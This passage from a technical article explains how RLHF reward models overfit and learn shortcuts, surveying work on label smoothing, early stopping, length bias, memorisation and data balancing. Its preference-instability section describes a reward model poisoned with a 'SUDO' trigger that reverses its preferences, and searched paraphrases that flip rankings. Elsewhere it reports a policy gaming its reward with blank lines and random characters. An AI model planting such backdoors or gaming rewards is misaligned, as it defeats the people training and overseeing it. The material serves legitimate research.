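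Averaging also changes how much each prompt counts. In a shuffled dataset, a prompt with nine responses supplies 36 comparisons and one with four supplies six. The grouped loss gives both prompts the same weight.

Some of the benefit may come from making fewer updates. With 33,207 prompts in batches of 64, the epoch took about 520 updates. Shuffled comparisons in batches of 64 would have taken between about 3,100 and 18,700, depending on how many responses the labellers ranked per prompt. InstructGPT's results do not separate the effect of fewer updates from the effect of grouping.

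The same problem could arise with final-turn pairs, since several comparisons from one conversation share most of their text. Keeping those comparisons in one batch would be a natural precaution.

### Three responses and one unlucky label

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) explains overfitting with a small example. A prompt has three possible responses. The first has a true reward of 1, and the other two have a true reward of 0. People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so the first response beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one of the first with the third.

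The 1,000 comparisons determine the first gap well. The first response wins about 731 of them, so the best fit is a score gap of 1.0. Chance variation in the number of wins typically shifts the fitted gap by only about 0.07.

The first and third responses are compared only once, so no contrary labels limit the gap between their scores. If the first response wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the best fit is an infinite gap. There is a 27% chance that the third response wins instead. The best fit then puts it infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained to maximise the score will always choose the third response, whose true reward is 0.

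More data does not necessarily prevent overfitting. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-response problem in which the fitted model has at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily high expected loss on new comparisons. This chance rises with the number of rarely compared responses. If labellers compare each of ten poor responses with the best one once, there is a 96% chance that at least one poor response wins, which is enough to make the policy favour a poor response.

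Labellers judge most pairs in a real preference dataset only once or a few times, so almost every pair resembles the third response's single comparison. A reward model does not store a separate score for each response, so it cannot fit every label as freely as in the example. But the sharp drops in training loss suggest that large networks can come close to doing so.

Zhu and colleagues call this uneven coverage the root cause of reward overfitting, though they acknowledge that bias in the data may also contribute. Their example shows how random labelling errors can do harm, but it does not cover errors that most labellers share.

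### Why a little training can be safer

Zhu and colleagues show that if all three scores start at zero and training takes a single gradient step on the whole dataset, each response's score becomes proportional to its wins minus its losses. If the first response wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second and loses its only comparison with the third, its total is 731 − 270 = 461. The third response has a total of 1, and the second has −462. The first response gets the highest score despite its unlucky loss to the third.

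One step works here because the score reflects both how often a response won and how often labellers compared it. A response that won 60 of 100 comparisons gets 20 (60 wins minus 40 losses), while one that won all five gets 5. This makes the policy less likely to favour a response that won a few comparisons by chance, but it also underrates good responses that labellers rarely saw.

The result applies to a full epoch only by analogy, because an epoch takes hundreds or thousands of steps and whole responses seldom recur in language data. But features such as a clear explanation or an obvious factual error appear in many pairs, so a network can learn them in one pass, while learning the quirks of a single pair may take several. This would explain why the first epoch helps and later ones often do not.

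### Softening the labels

Stopping early has a cost, because the scores may still be far from their best values even for well-covered pairs. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose iterative data smoothing, which changes the labels as training proceeds. A label starts at 1 if the first response in the pair won and 0 if it lost. After each epoch, the method mixes in the reward model's own prediction:

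new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × σ(first response's score − second response's score).

The next epoch uses the new label, y, in the loss

loss = −y log σ(gap) − (1 − y) log σ(−gap).

Suppose the original label is 1, β is 0.7 and the reward model gives the first response a 60% chance of winning. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.94, whereas with the original label it would keep falling as the gap widened.

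Under this rule, the 1,000 comparisons in the example move the gap towards 1.0 before their labels soften much. The single comparison barely changes the scores, so the model's prediction stays near 50%, the label drifts towards 0.5 and its effect on the scores fades. β must be small enough for well-covered pairs to reach the right gap before their labels soften much, and large enough for the labels of rare pairs to soften in time.

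The method still depends on when training stops. Zhu and colleagues prove that if training continues indefinitely, the labels on common comparisons soften as well, and all the scores become equal. They also tried a version that reduces the weight of uncertain pairs without changing their labels. In theory it can settle on the correct scores, but in preliminary experiments it did worse and overfitted.

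In a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, ordinary training overfitted while iterative data smoothing kept improving. Lowering the scores of rarely compared options to account for uncertainty did not prevent overfitting, possibly because the scores had no upper limit. The simulation used only one random seed.

They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A 6-billion-parameter gold reward model relabeled the data by sampling from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. The ordinary reward models began to overfit after one to two epochs, while held-out loss kept falling for the models trained with softened labels.

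The difference also appeared in reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter policy against the version of each reward model with the lowest held-out loss. The gold score started to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with those trained on softened labels. Because the ordinary models were already selected this way, softened labels appear to have a benefit beyond that of early stopping.

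The source of the benefit is less clear. With β at 0.7, the original label has a weight of 30% after one epoch, 9% after two and 3% after three, so later epochs mostly train the model on its own earlier predictions. The team also found that it helped to return to the best version of the model so far at the end of each epoch, because badly softened labels could make the model worse. The policy was very small by current standards, and a model supplied the gold scores, so the size of the benefit in a modern system with human labels is uncertain.

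### Repeated epochs against new comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. To test whether small datasets gave the models too few training steps, the team trained for four epochs instead of one, which did not change the gold score. Training for one epoch on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

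Training on the same comparisons again was therefore no substitute for collecting new ones. The extra epochs did no harm, though, which is evidence against a strict one-epoch rule.

The labels may explain the difference between the two results. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, so their data contained no chance errors for the reward model to memorise. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the worse response sometimes won by chance, as it does when people judge. The two experiments also used different models and prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would train on the same pairs with both kinds of label, for one to five epochs.

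Noise is probably not the only cause of overfitting. More than half of Nemotron-Cascade's training pairs came from NVIDIA's heavily filtered HelpSteer datasets, and a single epoch still gave the best results. However, filtering cannot remove every error, and the best results can also come after one epoch because further epochs bring no improvement, even without overfitting.

### When loss worsens but accuracy holds

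Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) report the clearest exception to the one-epoch rule in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of why RLHF makes answers longer. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets for five epochs to follow how the score gaps changed, and held-out accuracy did not fall significantly. For the reward models used in reinforcement learning, they stopped training when accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs.

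Most training pairs still had score gaps near zero in the later epochs, so these models had apparently memorised little. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. This may have limited memorisation.

A reward model can overfit even if its held-out accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, with a gap of 1 between the scores in every pair. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training widens every gap to 4 without changing any ranking, accuracy is still 70%, but the average loss doubles to 1.22, far more than the 0.69 it would get by predicting even odds every time. The loss is now close to 0 on the pairs it ranks correctly but about 4 on each pair it ranks incorrectly.

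Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their ranking. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^score. The table applies this to the three responses from the earlier example, assuming they start equally likely.

| Scores for the three responses | Probability of the first response | Probability of the third response | Average true reward |
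|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (correct) | 58% | 21% | 0.58 |
| 1, 0, 1.1 | 40% | 45% | 0.40 |
| 1, 0, 4 | 5% | 94% | 0.05 |

The second and third rows rank the responses identically, so they have the same accuracy, but the larger error does far more damage. Neither error would show up in a test of accuracy on similar data, because only one comparison in 1,001 involves the third response, and ranking it above the first lowers accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points.

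Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a dataset of Reddit summaries. Repeated epochs barely reduced the ordinary reward models' accuracy, and loss differed little between the two training methods, but the policies trained against the two kinds of reward model still differed significantly in gold score.

A uniform error in scale is easy to fix by rescaling the scores, but rescaling cannot correct a reward model that overrates only some responses. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on all-or-nothing labels, which contained no information about how confident the gold model was, so they rescaled each proxy's scores afterwards to minimise its loss on graded labels. Rescaling does not affect best-of-N sampling, which depends only on how the responses are ranked. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, multiplying every score by four has the same effect as cutting the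 penalty to a quarter.

A higher held-out loss does not always make the finished system worse. InstructGPT's supervised models also had their lowest held-out loss after one epoch, yet people preferred the responses of models trained for longer. The supervised models learned to imitate written answers, so this finding may not apply to reward models. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, even if they differ in size and training data.

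A policy can exploit even a reward model trained for a single epoch. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025) trained a reward model on comparisons of court summaries. It overfitted so easily that they used one epoch and a low learning rate. The policy still learned to raise its score with blank lines, random characters and unfinished word endings. Training became much more stable once they normalised the rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the policy's summaries overlapped slightly less with those written by lawyers than they had before reinforcement learning.

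### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to test the reward model regularly on held-out pairs and keep the best version. Loss is usually a more sensitive guide than accuracy. With 500 held-out pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a real decline could easily go unnoticed. Loss also rises when the model becomes overconfident, even before any ranking changes. The developer needs a separate test set for the final result, as Zhu and colleagues had, because picking the best of many versions inflates its score on the pairs used to choose it.

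A stopping rule based on training loss needs fewer resources but cannot detect overfitting directly. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), which trains agents from comparisons and demonstrations of good behaviour, uses such a rule. Reward model training stops once the loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row, or after 256 epochs. The researchers consider overfitting less of a concern with comparisons alone than with demonstrations, which are easier to tell apart from the agent's behaviour. They also repeatedly update the reward model as the agent changes, so their experience is weak evidence about a chatbot's reward model that is trained only once.

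### Training only a small head

Another option is to freeze the language model and train a small head on its internal representations, which leaves fewer weights to adjust. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first trained two Qwen3 models on about 95,000 preference pairs with LoRA and then froze them. They added five linear heads, each of which predicts one quality of a response, such as accuracy or clarity. They trained the heads on 18,800 responses that two stronger language models had rated from 1 to 5 on each quality. The reward is the average of the five predictions.

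The heads trained for up to 600 epochs, but each epoch was one update on the whole dataset. They therefore received at most 600 updates, not many more than InstructGPT's reward model received in one epoch. Comparing epochs between studies can be misleading when their batch sizes differ this much, and here it exaggerates the departure from the one-epoch rule.

Even a linear head can overfit. In the smaller model, each head had 30,720 weights, which was more than its number of training responses. The team tried two strengths of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and stopped training a head when its held-out loss had not improved for 60 epochs.

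| Average score on four benchmarks | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA reward model without the heads | 61.3% | 62.5% |
| Heads on the original language model | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| Heads on the LoRA-trained model | 66.0% | 68.1% |

The heads did better than the LoRA reward model even on top of a language model that had never been trained on preferences. But they learned from the stronger models' ratings, so the gain may have little to do with overfitting. Ratings also give the head a specific target value, such as 4, which single comparisons do not. Isolating the effect of a small head would require training it on the same preference pairs as the LoRA model, using the ordinary loss.

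### Changing the loss or the labels

Other remedies limit how far the scores can spread. The three-response example, in which both true gaps are 1.0, shows how these remedies differ when the third response wins its only comparison by luck.

| Method | First response's score minus second's | First response's score minus third's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, fully fitted | 1.0 | −∞ |
| Margin loss with m = 1, fully fitted | 1.6 | −∞ |
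| Label smoothing at 10% | 0.8 | −2.2 |
| Penalty on squared scores | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| One gradient step, scaled to make the first gap 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The margin loss subtracts the labeller's stated margin from the score gap, which makes overfitting slightly worse. It inflates well-measured gaps and still allows gaps to become infinite.

Label smoothing replaces every 1 with a slightly lower number, here 0.9, and every 0 with 0.1. The loss on a single comparison is then lowest at a reward gap of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. This limits the gap an unlucky label can produce, but the wrong response still gets the higher reward. Smoothing also shrinks the well-measured gap, because it adjusts a label backed by 1,000 comparisons as much as a label backed by one.

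The penalty in the table adds the sum of the three squared scores to the total loss. A thousand comparisons outweigh it, so the first gap barely changes. Only one win supports the third response's score, so the penalty keeps that score below the first response's. At half the penalty strength, the third response still scores higher than the first. Developers more often use weight decay, which affects the scores less directly.

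Cohere used softened labels on a large scale for *Command A*. To avoid repeating data, the team trained its reward model in two stages. The first was a single epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples, which an ensemble of existing reward models had relabelled. The second used much smaller batches and a peak learning rate less than a tenth as high. The reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, but the score reflects the extra data and the second stage as well as the softened labels.

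## Shortcuts that reward models learn from their data

A reward model that has memorised individual comparisons does worse on held-out pairs, so developers can detect memorisation by testing on them. This test is much less useful when the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with preference in the dataset but is not the reason for it. Training and held-out pairs usually come from the same labellers, prompts and response models, so a shortcut that predicts the labels in one set also predicts them in the other.

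*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the longer response wins 80% of the time, so a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the best such model scores the longer response log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher in every pair. Its average loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for always predicting even odds. Its accuracy and loss look just as good on a random held-out set, where the longer response wins at the same rate. On responses whose length is unrelated to their quality, its accuracy drops to 50%.

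More data of the same kind doesn't help if the feature and quality always go together. Suppose the score is a × quality + b × length, and in every training pair the two responses differ in quality by the same amount as they differ in length. Only the sum a + b then affects the loss, so a model that uses only quality and a model that uses only length can fit equally well. Real datasets contain exceptions, such as the 20% of pairs in which the shorter response is preferred, but a large network can memorise many of them individually and still use the shortcut for everything else.

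### Length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how strongly reward models rely on response length. They used three datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared answers to open-ended questions; Stack, in which upvotes ranked technical answers; and RLCD, in which a language model wrote deliberately good and bad replies. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

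These imbalances are mild, but the reward models depended heavily on length. Across eight responses to the same prompt, score and length had an average correlation of 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT reward model ranked 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly, only about six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer. When the reward models were confidently wrong about a training pair, they had almost always scored the longer response higher.

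The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained against the learned reward models were preferred 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

The simulated annotators were language models, which may themselves favour length, but this can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers than the length formula on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write longer answers. If so, length was a partly useful signal, which makes it harder to remove without also losing information about quality.

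### Measuring what a reward model memorises

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* offers a way to separate what a reward model has learned in general from what it has stored about particular pairs. It uses counterfactual memorisation, which compares models that trained on a pair with models that did not:

counterfactual memorisation = average probability given to the labeller's choice by models trained on the pair − average probability given to it by models not trained on the pair.

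Suppose a user preferred a one-word answer to a three-paragraph one. Models trained on this pair give the user's choice an average 85% chance of being preferred, and models trained without it give 30%. The difference, 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55, is the pair's counterfactual memorisation. The 30% average means that the models' general rules favour the longer answer, which the user rejected. The rise to 85% means that training on the pair overrode those rules for this pair alone.

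A small difference can mean either that the models predict a pair well whether or not they have seen it, or that they fail on it even after training. For example, counterfactual memorisation is 0.03 for a pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.92, and also for a pair with averages of 0.30 and 0.27. The researchers therefore analysed both averages as well as the difference.

They applied the measure to two datasets of conversations in which users rated the replies they received. PRISM has 57,900 preference pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries. Each conversation began with up to four replies from a pool of 21 language models, and the model that wrote the user's favourite then supplied both replies at every later turn. The study also used a part of COMMUNITY with 137,000 pairs from about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four replies at each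 turn of these conversations.

For each dataset, the researchers trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 different subsets, with each pair included in 20 of them and left out of the other five. Like the InstructGPT team, they split the data by user, so a model could not learn a held-out person's tastes from that person's other comparisons.

Training lasted three epochs, longer than necessary, to make memorisation visible. Held-out accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY between the first and third epochs.

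To find out what kinds of pair the models memorised, the team described each response with 84 features, including length, politeness and whether it refused the request, and added the datasets' records about users and models. They then trained a small network to predict the memorisation figures from the differences between the two responses in each pair, and used a standard attribution method to estimate how much each group of features contributed. The features explained 39% of the variation in counterfactual memorisation on PRISM and about a third on COMMUNITY.

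### What the models memorised

The reward models memorised pairs in which users had a strong preference. On PRISM, the preference margin was about three times as important for predicting performance on training pairs as on held-out pairs. On COMMUNITY, where the researchers estimated the margin from users who had seen the same prompt, it was about twice as important. The models became very confident about the clear-cut pairs in their training data, but this barely helped them with new ones.

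The researchers call this a misallocation, because an ideal model would apply general rules to obvious pairs and reserve memorization for difficult ones. They attribute it to the fact that widening the score gap on an obvious pair is a safe way to lower the training loss. The loss used on PRISM included the stated margin, which might have produced the pattern. The loss used on COMMUNITY did not, so that result is better evidence.

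On PRISM, the strongest influence on memorisation was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models never saw the language models' names, but each has a recognisable style. The reward models ranked the 21 language models much as users did, which is partly reasonable, since some do write better answers than others. But when a usually weaker language model had written the better answer, the reward models' performance dropped substantially on pairs they had not trained on and only moderately on pairs they had.

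In COMMUNITY, which has only one author, the characteristics of users mattered more. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education, who made up about 14% of users. Nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment aimed at people with less education. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, and concluded that the models had memorised a trace of how the dataset was collected.

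That conclusion is open to question. When the team held out one user from the second round, most of the others remained in the training data, so the models should have learned any habit the whole group shared and applied it to the held-out user. Their poor performance on held-out users suggests instead that these people's choices were hard to predict from one another's, so the models had to learn each person's choices separately.

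Length and complexity mattered about twice as much on held-out pairs as on training pairs, the opposite pattern to margin. The reward models defaulted to the longer and more complex response on held-out pairs, but had learned the exceptions in the training pairs. Similarly, they easily predicted that users would prefer a reply that did what they asked, but had to memorise cases in which users preferred a refusal. On PRISM, they also tended to memorise pairs involving disclaimers.

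A second analysis supports this account. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into a few separate features, and had a language model describe what each feature responded to. In PRISM, the pairs that models predicted well even without training on them tended to have long, neutral, fully compliant chosen responses, while the most heavily memorised pairs had brief ones, sometimes a single word. On COMMUNITY, the features were much harder to tell apart.

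Each held-out average covers only five models, so the figures for individual pairs are noisy. If the five predictions for a pair had a standard deviation of 0.2, their average would have a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also finds only associations, so it cannot show that a reward model uses a feature internally. That would require changing the feature inside the model and measuring the effect on the score.

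A smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results and slightly more memorisation, but the researchers do not extend their conclusions to models above 10 billion parameters. Larger models may depend less on surface features. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters for Nemotron-Cascade and found that the smaller ones gave more weight to style than to overall quality. Policies trained against the smaller ones also had larger drops in score when the chat benchmark controlled for style.

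### Fluent answers and unsupported verdicts

Some shortcuts are harder to measure than length. In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model on a separate set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose the better response 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people. But it was confidently wrong on three comparisons, each time preferring a polished, detailed but misleading response to one that admitted ignorance.

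The worst case was a question about how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant apologised for not knowing and suggested a Google search. In the worse one, it claimed to have done one and confidently stated that the Electoral College has 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of them. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270. The reward model scored the false answer much higher.

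Bai and colleagues point out that Anthropic researchers had written the false answer, whereas the reward model had trained only on text from language models. The answer may therefore have been unlike anything in the training data. The labels could also have contributed, because Anthropic's workers did little fact-checking and would often have preferred a fluent answer with subtle errors when they labelled the training data. The same mistake would then count as correct when the reward model was tested on held-out pairs labelled by the same workers.

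When a reward model explains its choices, researchers can check whether its correct verdicts have a sound basis. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generative reward model to list the differences between two responses, turn the important ones into criteria and then pick a winner. Rewarding the model only for picking the response that the label favoured raised its accuracy slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%, on HelpSteer3 pairs where the human annotators had agreed. But the share of the reference reasons that the model identified fell from 68.3% to 54.1%, and correct verdicts without matching evidence rose from 10.8% to 22.5%.

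When the reward also required the stated differences to match the reference reasons, accuracy reached 77.7% and unsupported correct verdicts fell to 4.6%. Language models prepared the reference reasons and did the matching, so the exact figures depend on their judgement. The reasons a model writes also may not be what determined its verdict. Still, someone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that training on labels had done no harm.

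### Preference instability

If a reward model relies on surface features, changing those features should change its preferences even when the meaning stays the same. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this, calling a preference unstable if the reward model ranks a pair correctly but reverses the ranking after a change that would not alter a person's preference.

The researchers changed the responses in two ways. In the first, they calculated which words most affected the score, had GPT-4o rewrite those words without changing the meaning, and repeated this until the ranking flipped, up to 15 times. In the second, they added a warning to the end of the better response, such as a note that it might be harmful or misleading, and added an endorsement to the end of the worse one. They tried up to five combinations of warning and endorsement per pair.

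The table gives the share of initially correct rankings that flipped. The pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness data and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Reward model | Harmlessness, paraphrase | Harmlessness, added phrases | TruthfulQA, paraphrase | TruthfulQA, added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
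| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver, 7 billion | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned model, 7 billion | 30.7% | 26.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

These are worst-case figures because the researchers searched for changes that would flip each ranking. An ordinary paraphrase would flip rankings less often. A person might also reasonably mark down an answer that includes a warning about itself, so not every flip caused by an added phrase is an error. The paraphrase results are harder to dismiss, since rewording reversed about two in five of the correct harmlessness rankings made by the Skywork models, which were among the best open reward models on public benchmarks.

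The TruthfulQA figures come from a small and unusual group of pairs. Before any changes, the Skywork models preferred the dataset's best answer in only 28.4% of cases, well below chance. An automatic similarity score determined which generated answers counted as wrong, so some labels may be mistaken.

The creators of the poisoned model deliberately planted a shortcut by altering 10% of its training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. Without the word, the model ranked 73.9% of the harmlessness pairs correctly, more than any of the other three. Adding the word flipped 92.5% of those correct rankings. An ordinary held-out set would not contain "SUDO", so the model could score perfectly on one and still have the shortcut.

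### Balancing a known feature

The most direct fix is to remove the correlation between the feature and the label. Singhal and colleagues did this for length by grouping pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, then discarding pairs until the longer response was preferred in half of each group's pairs. They also tried adding pairs in which a prompt's own rejected response was labeled better than a preferred response to a different prompt. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between its scores and response length.

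| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With responses from other prompts | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell by about eight or nine points. Some of that loss is expected even if the reward model has improved, because always preferring the longer response still raises accuracy on a test set where longer responses are more often labelled as better. The effect on policies is therefore more informative. On Stack, the policy trained against the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and simulated annotators preferred its answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, they preferred the answers of the policy trained with balanced data only 44% of the time.

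Balancing works only if the developer knows which feature to balance and can measure it. It also discards data, which is a problem when the dataset is small. The RLCD result shows that balancing can fail even for length. The balanced reward model still had a correlation of 0.62, perhaps because other features correlated with length also predicted the labels.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

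Liu and colleagues developed the idea of borrowed responses into a method that doesn't require a list of shortcuts. For each prompt, the method combines the prompt's own two responses with four borrowed from two other randomly chosen prompts. It keeps the original label for the prompt's own pair. It then labels each of the prompt's own responses as better than each borrowed one, which gives eight more pairs, and labels every pair of borrowed responses as a tie, which gives another six.

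Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the original pairs. It wins half of the eight new pairs with a winner, on average, because chosen and rejected responses appear equally often as winners and losers. If all the pairs count equally, the longer response now wins (0.8 + 8 × 0.5) / 9, or 53%, of those with a winner. The new pairs also weaken the link between winning and bold text, stock openings or any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, even if nobody has noticed that feature.

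With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with direct preference optimisation on the improved model's judgements won 52.5% of comparisons on a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, up from 33.5%. This reward model takes both responses as input together and picks one, so the gains might differ for a model that scores each response separately.

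The method assumes that even a rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt. This is usually true of helpfulness data but not of red-teaming data, where the method would label a harmful answer as better than a harmless but irrelevant one.

Liu and colleagues argue that training on the added pairs removes the influence of features that don't depend on the prompt. But a reward model could still learn to prefer on-topic answers and, among those, the longer one, because this rule does depend on the prompt. Such a model would rank every borrowed response correctly and still get 80% of the original pairs right by counting tokens. Since nearly all of the policy's responses are on topic, the model would still judge them by length.

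### Editing the features that should matter

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model identifies the features that ought to determine quality for each question, then rewrites responses to change those features. This produces pairs in which the better response is known. If a rewrite changes only the accuracy of an answer, the reward model can rank the pair correctly only by recognising accuracy.

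Rewrites rarely change only the intended quality. Adding a missing fact makes an answer longer, so a pair meant to teach a reward model to prefer accuracy may also teach it to prefer length. The researchers acknowledge this and add tied pairs, which match two answers with a question that neither addresses. In their example, these ties teach a reward model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. This helps, but it leaves open the same loophole as borrowed responses.

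The approach also depends on the language model correctly identifying what matters. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses this type of repair with a simple linear classifier. Some of the classifier's inputs have a fixed relationship with the label, while the relationship of others can change between training and use. Training on the original data alone cannot separate the two kinds of input, because both predict the label.

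In a linear model like this, a pair that differs in one feature provides information only about that feature. If good answers are both accurate and clear, but every rewrite changes only accuracy, the new pairs provide no information about clarity. A reward model trained mostly on such pairs may give clarity too little weight.

### Removing the traces of how a pair was made

Pairs with a winner fixed in advance can introduce their own shortcuts. One dataset that Chen and colleagues use pairs programs with copies that contain a deliberate bug. Its creators removed comments that pointed out the bugs, since a reward model could otherwise identify the broken program from those comments alone. This assumes that the creators recognise all such clues. Artificial bugs may also be of only a few kinds, and a reward model trained to detect those might miss the errors that a policy makes by itself.

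Wang and colleagues addressed the authorship shortcut by reversing which model wrote the better answer. In about 36,000 of their pairs, the preferred answer comes from a weaker model and the rejected one from a stronger model responding to an altered prompt. They used two versions of DeepSeek-V3 and checked the altered prompts by hand and with a language model. They say it was crucial to get the stronger model to answer badly, because the reward model would otherwise have been able to tell the answers apart too easily.

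The method assumes that an off-topic answer from the stronger model is worse than an on-topic answer from the weaker one. It also teaches only one kind of fault, so a reward model can rank all these pairs correctly by checking whether the answer fits the prompt, without checking whether it is true. Subtly wrong answers would have required the second check, but the team failed to get them from strong models.

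### When authorship predicts the label

Pairs built on the Delta Learning Hypothesis work against these repairs because the large model's response is always labelled as preferred, so authorship predicts every label. PRISM had responses from 21 models, any of which could be preferred or rejected, yet authorship was still the strongest influence on what reward models trained on it memorised.

Adding reversed pairs, in which the small model's response wins, can cancel the overall link between authorship and the preference label. Suppose a judge compares 10,000 pairs and prefers the large model's response in 80% of them. Adding 6,000 reversed pairs gives each model 8,000 wins, so authorship alone no longer predicts the label. If the developer had labelled the large model's response as the winner every time, cancelling the link would take 10,000 reversed pairs.

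If the small model's answer is preferred only when the large model's is off topic, a reward model can learn to reject off-topic answers and prefer the large model's style in every other case. To prevent this, the data must include pairs in which both answers are on topic and the small model's is better. Someone has to compare the answers to find those pairs, which is the work that automatic labelling was meant to avoid.

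Another option is to take both responses from the same model, as in COMMUNITY, so that authorship cannot predict the label. The reward model must then learn from smaller differences, and the data covers only one model's range of mistakes. The reward model's held-out accuracy was still higher on COMMUNITY than on PRISM. The two datasets have different users and prompts, so this is not a fair test of the design, but it shows that a reward model can predict preferences well above chance without using authorship.

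## Testing whether a reward model generalises

The most reliable test of a reward model is to train a policy against it and have people judge the result, but this is slow and expensive. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the outcome also depends on the training algorithm and its settings, so a bad policy does not prove that the reward model was bad. Developers therefore test the reward model by itself first. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

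| Test | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out pairs | Memorised details of single comparisons | Anything the training and test pairs share, such as one user's near-identical prompts or a length shortcut |
| Unseen prompts | Dependence on familiar topics and wording | Labellers' habits and the styles of familiar response models |
| Unseen labellers | Individual labellers' quirks | Habits that all the labellers share, such as not checking facts |
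| Unseen response models | Recognising who wrote an answer instead of judging it | Odd responses that turn up only when something selects for high scores |
| Best-of-N selection | Overrated responses in a policy's ordinary output | Overrated responses too rare to appear in N samples |

Splitting the data by user (as the InstructGPT team did) or by conversation, instead of at random, makes the held-out set a test on unseen prompts without requiring more data. The other tests require a record of who labelled each pair, responses from other models, or new judgements of the responses that the reward model selects.

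### New labellers, new response models and selection

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT's reward models could predict the preferences of new labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups and left out each group in turn during training, using three random seeds. Accuracy was 72.4% (±0.4 points) on labellers from the training groups and 69.6% (±0.9 points) on new ones. Given these margins of error, the gap is probably real, but the models' advantage over random guessing was still seven-eighths as large on new labellers.

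This suggests that the reward models mostly learned preferences the labellers shared. It is not evidence that other people share them, because all five groups were hired through the same process and followed the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues also had the unscreened labellers, who supplied no training data, compare the finished policies. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did, but both sets of labellers came from the same two vendors.

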